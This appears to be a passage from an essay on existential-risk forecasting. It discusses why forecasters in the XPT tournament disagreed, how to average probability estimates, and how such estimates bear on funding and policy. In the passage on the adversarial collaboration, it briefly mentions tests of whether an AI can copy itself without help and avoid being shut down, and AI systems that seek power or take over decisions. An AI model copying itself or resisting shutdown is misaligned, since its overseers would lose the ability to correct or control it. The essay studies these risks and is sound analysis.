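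A precursor may also change the risk of a later catastrophe. Clancy notes that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19, and that the number of clinical trials grew by more than the expected deaths would normally have prompted. A deliberate attack that killed thousands might likewise lead to new vaccines and stricter controls on laboratories. A forecaster has to account for that response in the 5.5%, and it could even justify a figure below 1%. After the attack, the two forecasters would still differ by a factor of eleven on the probability that a catastrophe will follow, and the attack would not have tested that part of their estimates.

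## Why does discussion not bring the estimates together, and how should they be combined?

The XPT's organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments and gave them four months to discuss their forecasts, yet few people changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that this was true even of the most active participants. Learning that someone whose judgement you respect disagrees with you should by itself give you some reason to revise your estimate, so a gap that remains after months of discussion needs an explanation.

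### Why few participants changed their minds

Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be shown to be wrong. Exaggerating about 2100 carries almost no risk of embarrassment compared with exaggerating about next year.

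Two observations support this explanation. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts about AI. But both could have other causes. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s will also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the century, and people tend to assume that others think as they do, even if they have studied both sides fairly. Both observations also concern only the worried participants, although the sceptics were just as hard to persuade. Recording which arguments and sources people chose to read would be a more direct test.

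The observation about distant dates seems to conflict with the medians that Hadshar lists, because the ratio between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures for extinction through AI is largest for 2030. But the gap in percentage points is smallest for that date. An estimate of 0.02% is 200 times as high as one of 0.0001%, but it is not an extreme forecast.

The difference in percentage points is the right measure for comparing how many deaths two people expect, but the ratio between their estimates is better for judging how much evidence one would need to adopt the other's view. For the 2030 forecast, moving from the superforecasters' median to the experts' would require evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For the 2100 forecast, the evidence would need to be only about 8 times as likely.

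The wide ratio for 2030 may even fit the explanation about feedback. Although the date is near, both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive until then, so survival won't count much against either group's estimate. Feedback is much more useful on ordinary short-range questions, where the two sides mostly agreed. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI.

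Some participants had more mundane explanations. One said that everything took longer than expected, and that a single initial forecast about pandemics took 90 minutes. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this person had forgotten most of the details. They had about a dozen teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could ever change minds on such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

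Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI who is quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought the tournament had spread discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his colleagues took recent AI progress for hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. One person thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality, and McCluskey had some success by pointing him to Judea Pearl's work. A sceptical participant complained instead that most of the worried camp had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

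The organisers called a few forecasters back in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their answers.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

If the format was the problem, a smaller group with more time for a single subject should have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its 22 participants were the people whose thousand-year forecasts came up earlier. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video call, and tried to summarise each other's views.

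The table shows medians. "Catastrophe" here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
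| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the groups, measured in percentage points, shrank by a fifth, but the concerned group's final median was still 167 times the sceptics'. The narrowing was partly due to events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

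Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of their disagreement. They disagreed about what would happen after very capable AI is developed, not about whether it will exist this century. The sceptics expected about four more centuries to pass before AI displaced humans, while the concerned group's median date is 19 years away, just within the range of a twenty-year forecast made now. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

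These differences reflected more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents, and inferred that a more intelligent species would put people in similar danger. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting, and exchanging facts about AI can't easily settle how far to trust such arguments.

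The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without it. But for the pair of participants the institute used as typical, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

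The most informative questions were also different for the two groups. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI that actually tried to gain power. The institute illustrates a good question for each side with a person from each group:

| | Estimate now | If an event with a 20% chance happens | If it doesn't |
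|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

One event would reassure the concerned person, and another would alarm the sceptic. If neither happens, which is the most likely result, the gap between their estimates widens from 24 to about 29 points. Their estimates can therefore move further apart for years even if both people respond sensibly to the news.

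The project was small, and its members may have been harder to persuade than most because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the members of the concerned group. Eleven other people in that group might have stressed different reasons. Still, the project shows that 30 to 80 hours of serious work can fail to bring such people's estimates together.

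### Disagreement about a nuclear crisis

Forecasters can also disagree widely about near-term risks that don't involve AI. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of 4 million.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) mentions this case and describes a pilot study of how experts judge such dangers. In 2024, 36 people attended one-day workshops on a crisis between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They included forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries concerned. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029 that began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation through five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert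 by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

Estimates of the chance that one of the Chinese crises would end in an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. A person who gives each step a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1% arrives at 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about every step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome.

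The participants also disagreed about the route. A crisis could reach the last threshold in sixteen ways, since it could skip steps, and in discussion most people stressed how uncertain the course of events would be. Yet their estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that a crisis that reached the last threshold would do so by the single route each participant considered most likely. For each crisis, the participants named between five and eight different routes as the most likely.

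Unlike in the XPT, the specialists were no more pessimistic than the forecasters, but with so few people and such a wide spread, even a tenfold difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed. We also can't tell from the study whether discussion changes minds, because the organisers told participants not to reveal their numbers, to keep them from anchoring on one another's estimates. The organisers warn that if participants did share their numbers, some might converge only because of social pressure or lack of confidence, which would make the estimates seem more certain than they were.

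### Whom should an outsider believe?

If two well-informed groups disagree by a factor of 200, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 14 or more, since 14 times 14 is roughly 200. The disagreement alone does not show which one, or whether the best answer lies between their estimates.

There is now some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts on the pace of AI. Four AI results surprised both groups, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the experts had given them, on average, about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. Someone can accept the experts' view of the pace and still trust the superforecasters on the danger, though, since the groups disagreed about the danger even when both assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

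The usual argument for trusting superforecasters is their record, but that record comes from other subjects, and not all forecasters with good records give low estimates. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which did very well in a forecasting competition, give higher estimates of catastrophe from AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny and that the people involved come from overlapping communities.

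A person can also choose to defer to nobody. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the XPT's results challenged his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI. He had usually justified disagreeing with experts by saying that they had bad incentives or didn't understand probability, and neither reason applied here. But McCluskey's account convinced him that many participants had relied on poor arguments. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's median.

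Alexander sees the weakness of this position. People who reject vaccines also think the experts' arguments are poor, and he would like them to defer. As a compromise, he considers acting on the consensus while keeping a separate record of what one would believe without it. Such records also help anyone who averages estimates avoid counting one famous number many times.

Alexander has followed the subject for years, so he has more reason to keep his own estimate than someone who has just heard of it and has no evidence of their own. For most outsiders, giving the experts and the superforecasters equal weight is easier to defend, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved questions. But the result still depends on how the estimates are averaged. For extinction through AI by 2030, the experts gave 0.02% and the superforecasters 0.0001%. The ordinary average is about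 0.01%, while the geometric mean of their odds is 0.0014%, about a seventh as large.

### Three averages of six answers

The six Samotsvety estimates of the chance of an AI disaster within ten years were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by six, or 17.3%. The median is halfway between the two middle answers, 10% and 16%, which gives 13%. The team published 9.7%, rounded to 10% in its summary, which is the geometric mean of the odds:

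$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{4}{21}\times\frac{1}{49}\times\frac{7}{13}\right)^{1/6}\approx 0.108,\qquad p\approx 9.7\%.$$

The highest of these results is almost twice the lowest, although all three come from the same answers. They also change by different amounts when one forecaster changes an answer.

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
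|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
| The 40% becomes 90% | 25.7% | 13% | 14.3% |
| The 1% becomes 0.01% | 17.2% | 13% | 4.8% |
| The 1% becomes 0.0001% | 17.2% | 13% | 2.3% |
| The 1% becomes 0 | 17.2% | 13% | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the six has the correct view but has no idea which one. Each estimate then has a one in six chance of being the true risk, whether it is 40%, 35% or one of the others, and the overall probability is 17.3%. High estimates dominate this average. Adding a sceptic to one worried person can at most halve the result, however low the sceptic's estimate. This is reasonable if the sceptic may be wrong, but a single careless answer of 90% can also badly distort the average.

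The geometric mean of odds treats the six answers as imperfect measurements of the same thing. It assumes that a forecaster is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, so these errors should cancel out. This suits small probabilities, where people disagree by orders of magnitude. The method also gives the same result whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after someone combines their answers, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. The arithmetic mean does so only if one also gives more weight to the forecasters who considered the evidence more likely.

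The difference between 0.01% and 0.0001% affects the geometric mean of the odds about as much as the difference between 1% and 50%, though the person who wrote the tiny number may have given no thought to the extra zeros. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other forecasters answered, because the odds are multiplied together. The seven zeros among the XPT's 163 answers on extinction through AI would make the geometric mean for the whole group zero. Similarly, a single answer of 100% would make the odds infinite and force the result to 100%.

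A researcher can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. For the XPT group, using one in a trillion instead of one in a million would lower the result by a factor of about 1.8. The choice matters much more with only six people, as the table shows.

The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. That protects it against typing errors, misread questions and people who exaggerate to influence the result, which is a good reason to use it for a large survey. But it would stay at 13% even if the two highest forecasters had strong evidence and raised their answers to 99%. With few people, it can also depend heavily on who took part. Removing the forecaster who answered 1% would raise the median to 16%, and removing the one who answered 40% would lower it to 10%.

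The order of the calculation also matters for a twenty-year estimate. If each forecaster's yearly hazard is constant, converting the six answers to twenty years and then taking their arithmetic mean gives 29%, while converting the ten-year mean of 17.3% gives 32%. The lower figure is correct for someone who thinks one of the six is right, because a decade without such a disaster would be evidence for the lower estimates.

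Using any of the three averages means assuming that the forecasters know much the same things. Suppose two people start at 1% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each moves to 9.2%, and every average of their answers is 9.2%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would be at 50%. So it is worth asking forecasters for their reasons before averaging their numbers.

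### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging works because individual mistakes partly cancel out, as they did in the XPT's median forecasts. But a mistake that everyone makes stays in the average. If $s$ is the typical size of the shared error and $e$ that of each person's own error, and the individual errors are independent, then the typical error of the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$\sqrt{s^2+\frac{e^2}{n}}.$$

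Suppose both kinds of error are typically a factor of 10, and someone combines the estimates with a geometric mean. One forecaster is then typically wrong by a factor of 26, the average of six by a factor of 12, and the average of 169 by a factor of 10. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first few people, and adding more forecasters cannot bring the typical error below a factor of 10.

The individual errors may not cancel out well either. Cooke (2026) finds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that, in a large collection of expert forecasts with known outcomes, huge errors are far more common than a bell curve would predict. With errors like these, an average can keep jumping as new answers come in instead of settling down. Cooke's data are single best guesses of quantities, whereas probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far extreme answers can move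 their arithmetic mean. Extremely small answers can still pull their geometric mean far down.

Forecasters of existential catastrophe are likely to share errors because they read the same few reports, see one another's figures and have all lived in a world where no such catastrophe has happened. Nobody can measure these errors directly, but the XPT's forecasts of the cost of hydrogen show why weighting the groups differently may not correct them. The two groups' medians were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50, so any weighted average of the medians would have been at least $3 too low.

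## What decisions can such numbers support?

An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is still good enough for some decisions. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses of a probability. Prediction needs the most accuracy, because comparing the costs and benefits of a measure, or pricing insurance, requires knowing how likely the disaster is. Setting priorities may only require knowing which of two disasters is more likely. Coordination needs only a figure that people accept for the time being so that they can get on with other work. For example, people planning food stores for a nuclear winter might agree that the chance of a nuclear war within twenty years is at least 1%, without settling how much higher it is.

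Even a ranking of risks can depend on the time horizon. The XPT superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, but less likely to do so by 2050. The most probable disaster also doesn't always deserve the most money. As Hadshar points out, the size of a risk doesn't matter to a decision if nobody can reduce it, and a small risk may deserve more money if people currently spend very little on it. Rowe and Beard consider ranking disasters by their worst outcome and ignoring probability, but this method can't rank extinction risks because they all have the same worst outcome.

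A number made for one purpose can be far too inaccurate for another. The rough figure in Stern's review of climate change may be good enough for weighing distant benefits, which is how he used it, but anyone using it to set a budget for preventing extinction would first have to check whether it was accurate enough.

### 820 lives or 82 million

Suppose a measure would cut the probability of human extinction in the next ten years by a tenth. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 820 million times the probability of extinction without the measure. The table shows this number for three probabilities. The lowest two are the XPT medians for extinction through AI by 2030, from the superforecasters and the AI experts, treated here as ten-year figures. The last two columns show the most the measure could cost and still be worthwhile, first for a government that would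 pay $10 million to prevent one death, then for a charity that could save a life elsewhere for $5,000.

| Risk of extinction within ten years | Expected lives saved | Highest cost for the government | Highest cost for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 820 | $8.2 billion | $4.1 million |
| 0.02% | 164,000 | $1.6 trillion | $820 million |
| 10% | 82 million | $820 trillion | $410 billion |

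The $820 trillion is several years of the whole world's output, so at a 10% risk the practical limit is what people can afford. For smaller sums, one can turn the calculation round and ask how high the risk must be to justify the cost:

$$p^*=\frac{\text{cost}}{820\text{ million}\times\text{value of one life}}.$$

For the government, a measure that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 8 million. All three probabilities are higher than that, so the superforecasters and the experts should both support it. A measure that costs $1 trillion, such as a long delay to a valuable technology, is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.012%. That threshold lies between the two groups' figures, so the decision depends on which group the government believes. The charity's threshold for the $1 billion measure is 0.024%, just above the experts' figure, so it should turn the measure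 down whichever group it believes, but it should pay if the risk is 10%.

Some choices don't depend on the probability. If two measures against the same danger cost the same, and one cuts the risk by a tenth and the other by a twentieth, the first is better whether the risk is 10% or one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, but a reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. The $1 billion measure in the example is good value at a 10% risk, but it leaves a risk of 9%, or 738 million expected deaths. People can therefore agree to fund it and still disagree about whether much more is needed.

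The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is also a guess, and often a less certain one than the estimate of the risk itself. If the measure cuts the risk by only a thousandth, every figure in the table is a hundred times too high. The 820 lives are an average. At a risk of one in a million, the measure has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, and some people would rather save a few hundred for certain.

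The measure could save more expected lives by preventing smaller disasters than by preventing extinction. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If the measure also cut that risk by a tenth, it would save at least 8,200 expected lives, ten times the 820 from reducing extinction risk. So people who think extinction is very unlikely still have a reason to support such measures if they also work against disasters that leave survivors.

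All these figures leave out future generations. Counting everyone who might ever be born gives far larger numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning would always make preventing extinction everyone's top priority.

### Agreeing on what to do

The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI.

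The superforecasters thought a global catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely to come from nuclear weapons as from AI. They still gave AI most of the extra money, perhaps because they thought it was underfunded at the time. They also considered AI the most likely cause of extinction by 2100, as the experts did. How people divide a fixed sum shows only how they rank the options, not how large they think the sum should be. Two people could both give AI the largest share, even if one wanted the world to spend $1 billion and the other $1 trillion. The questions also had no deadline, so the answers don't show what the superforecasters would fund if they cared only about the next ten years.

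The nuclear study by Williams and colleagues comes closer to a real decision. Participants judged six policies and clearly favoured two. One was a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk during a crisis, even after physical damage or a cyberattack. The other was a "failsafe review", in which each of these states looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident and plans how to prevent them. Participants also estimated how likely each policy was to be adopted, with and without $500 million of funding to promote it.

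The table combines these answers. The expected lives saved are the 10 million deaths in the study's definition of a catastrophe, multiplied by the risk, the cut in the risk and the increase in the chance of adoption.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Network: cut in the risk | 25% | 15% |
| Network: chance of adoption without and with funding | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
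| Network: expected lives saved by the funding | 12,500 | 1,200 |
| Reviews: cut in the risk | 20% | 10% |
| Reviews: chance of adoption without and with funding | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Reviews: expected lives saved by the funding | 15,000 | 300 |

The cost per expected life saved ranges from about $33,000 to $1.7 million. A government that pays $10 million to prevent a death should fund both policies, whichever group it believes, and the charity should fund neither. But a government that can afford only one should choose the reviews if it believes the experts, and the network if it believes the superforecasters. The choice differs mostly because the two groups disagree about whether money would get the reviews adopted. Their estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe don't affect the choice, because that risk multiplies the benefit of both policies equally.

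The calculation is rough, because it multiplies medians and counts only the minimum number of deaths, and nobody has tested the participants' skill at judging such policies. Still, the two groups' estimates of how much the policies would reduce the risk differed by at most a factor of two, while their estimates of the risk itself differed by a factor of five. With all six policies together, the experts expected the risk to fall by 50% and the superforecasters expected it to fall by 42%.

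### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A measure against AI risk may cost more than money if it delays a technology that would make people richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for such wealth. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over all important decisions, it may grow by 30% a year, but there is a probability $p$ that everyone dies at once. The planner adds up wellbeing over all future years, counting each year about 3% less than the one before, and gives extinction a value of zero. If $W_0$ is the total without a takeover and $W_A$ the total with a takeover that goes well, the planner should accept the gamble only if

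$$(1-p)\,W_A>W_0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}.$$

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with the degree of risk aversion, $\theta$. Here, the wellbeing from consumption $C$ is $(C^{1-\theta}-1)/(1-\theta)$, so if $\theta$ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become.

| Risk aversion $\theta$ | Share of the ceiling that people have already reached | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
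|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No ceiling | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | No ceiling | 45% |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a $\theta$ of 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals treat risk, and so arrive at 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) In the XPT's follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and experts gave 6%. These estimates don't assume an AI takeover, which would presumably raise them. If $\theta$ is 1.5, both groups should reject the gamble, and if it is 1, both should accept it. The choice of $\theta$ is a value judgement that forecasting can't settle, and it matters more here than the sixfold disagreement between the groups.

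The 0.28% also depends on an assumption, implied by the published results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life has no value in the model. That is why the second column shows them so close to the ceiling, with almost nothing to gain from growth. If they consumed only 100 times that amount, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. Growiec and Prettner advise caution because they use one number to represent both how people feel about uneven consumption over their lives and how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. They also note that the planner would accept more risk if AI reduced other dangers, for example by designing vaccines.

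Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety. Even with $\theta$ at 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because consumption grows by 30% a year, so the remaining eighth would reach today's full level in about seven years. The figure doesn't mean that people should give up seven eighths of what they consume today, but it does suggest that almost any plausible risk of this kind would justify spending far more on safety than the tiny fraction of world output that they report.

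### Do high stakes lower the bar?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people can therefore take a warning seriously before anyone has settled the probability. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm.

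Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them the day before the launch. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price says the standard for a danger to eight billion people should be far stricter than for a shuttle. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit.

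If that limit applied to a whole decade, even the superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction through AI by 2030 would exceed it. But the comparison is loose, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and nobody has said what counts as one flight for AI. The limit shows how strict we are about familiar dangers, but we can't derive an exact limit for AI from it.

One objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a way for a new technology to kill everyone. Price calls this objection reasonable, but replies that we should consider the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The second reply is stronger for this century than for this decade, because the superforecasters' estimate for this decade is tiny.

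A better reply is that very small probabilities can't justify much as long as the stakes are finite. If someone invents a scenario with a 1 in a trillion chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life. The principle would forbid nearly everything only if the stakes could grow without limit, for example if we also counted future people. With a quadrillion of them, the expected loss in the same scenario would be 1,000 lives.

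Taking a warning seriously also requires much less than acting on it in full. Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom. A government can follow both rules by funding research into a danger it considers unproven and refusing to ban the technology. If it does consider a ban, Price's principle applies to the ban too, because Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions would themselves raise the risk of catastrophe, and that warning also has very high stakes.

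### Should forecasters publish a number at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a probability estimate can mislead policymakers. Experts turn vague fears into a precise figure, which policymakers then turn back into a vague fear. Their example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who gave a p(doom) of 15% and described this as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

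Published figures can also influence later ones. If a future tournament rewards participants for predicting one another's answers, they may start from the XPT's medians and adjust them slightly. The estimates would then move closer together without any new evidence. Rowe and Beard add that an overconfident or mistaken number can lead to a worse decision than no number.

Rowe and Beard mention an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%, which is between 0.01% and 52% over ten years. They say that journalists and policymakers often replace such a range with its middle or one of its ends, or decide that people who know so little can be ignored. They think the high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention. But an upper limit can be high simply because the estimator knows little, so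 the argument is more convincing when the limit stays high after decades of research, as it has for the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide.

Words can mislead just as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30%. Williams and colleagues recount that the chiefs told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. Another study from that year found that forecasts became less accurate when researchers replaced precise numbers with broad ranges similar to verbal descriptions. That study wasn't about extinction, however, and precise numbers may add little accuracy when forecasters can't tell one in a million from one in a thousand.

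A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. If a government accepts the earlier example's assumptions about the $1 billion measure's effect and the value of a life, but still rejects the measure, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 8 million. If it never states that figure, nobody can challenge it or check later whether the officials who relied on it had good judgement.

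Publishers can reduce most of the harm from numbers by explaining them better, but assumptions stay hidden until somebody states them. This favours publishing an estimate when a decision depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the decision doesn't depend on it, as in a choice between two measures against the same danger, publishing a number risks misuse without helping anyone. An analyst can then describe the possible causes of a catastrophe and how they affect one another, without estimating its total probability.

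### What a usable estimate contains

A policymaker can't do much with "a 1% chance of nuclear doom". The next table shows how a panel might report the same 1%. The numbers are invented, except that the last row uses the nuclear experts' estimate of a 5% chance of a violent conflict between Russia and NATO and their view that such a conflict would triple the risk.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
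| Date | By the end of 2036 |
| Estimate and range | 1% on average; the ten members' answers run from 0.1% to 4% |
| Method | Private estimates after two rounds of discussion, starting from the record since 1945; arithmetic mean |
| Assumption | Governments keep their present precautions |
| What would change it | About 3% if Russian and NATO forces fight by 2030 with more than 500 deaths (a 5% chance); about 0.9% if they don't |

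Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with an account of its evidence and procedure, so that policymakers can judge whether the reasons are good enough. They praise the XPT for providing this. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they say governments should ignore surveys that report only totals.

The range in the table also needs an explanation, because it shows only how far the ten panel members disagree. Each member may be much less certain than their single answer suggests. Suppose one considers 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible. Their median is 0.1% and their average is 3.4%. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths, but many people would give the median if asked what they really believe. If panel members aren't told which to give, their answers may mix the two.

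The last row lets readers update the estimate themselves when news arrives and check that the parts fit together (5% of 3% plus 95% of 0.9% is about 1%). The panel should also say why it made the estimate. If its members only wanted to show that nuclear war deserves more research, they may not have cared whether the answer was 0.5% or 2%, but a government weighing a measure that is worthwhile only above 1% would need to know which.
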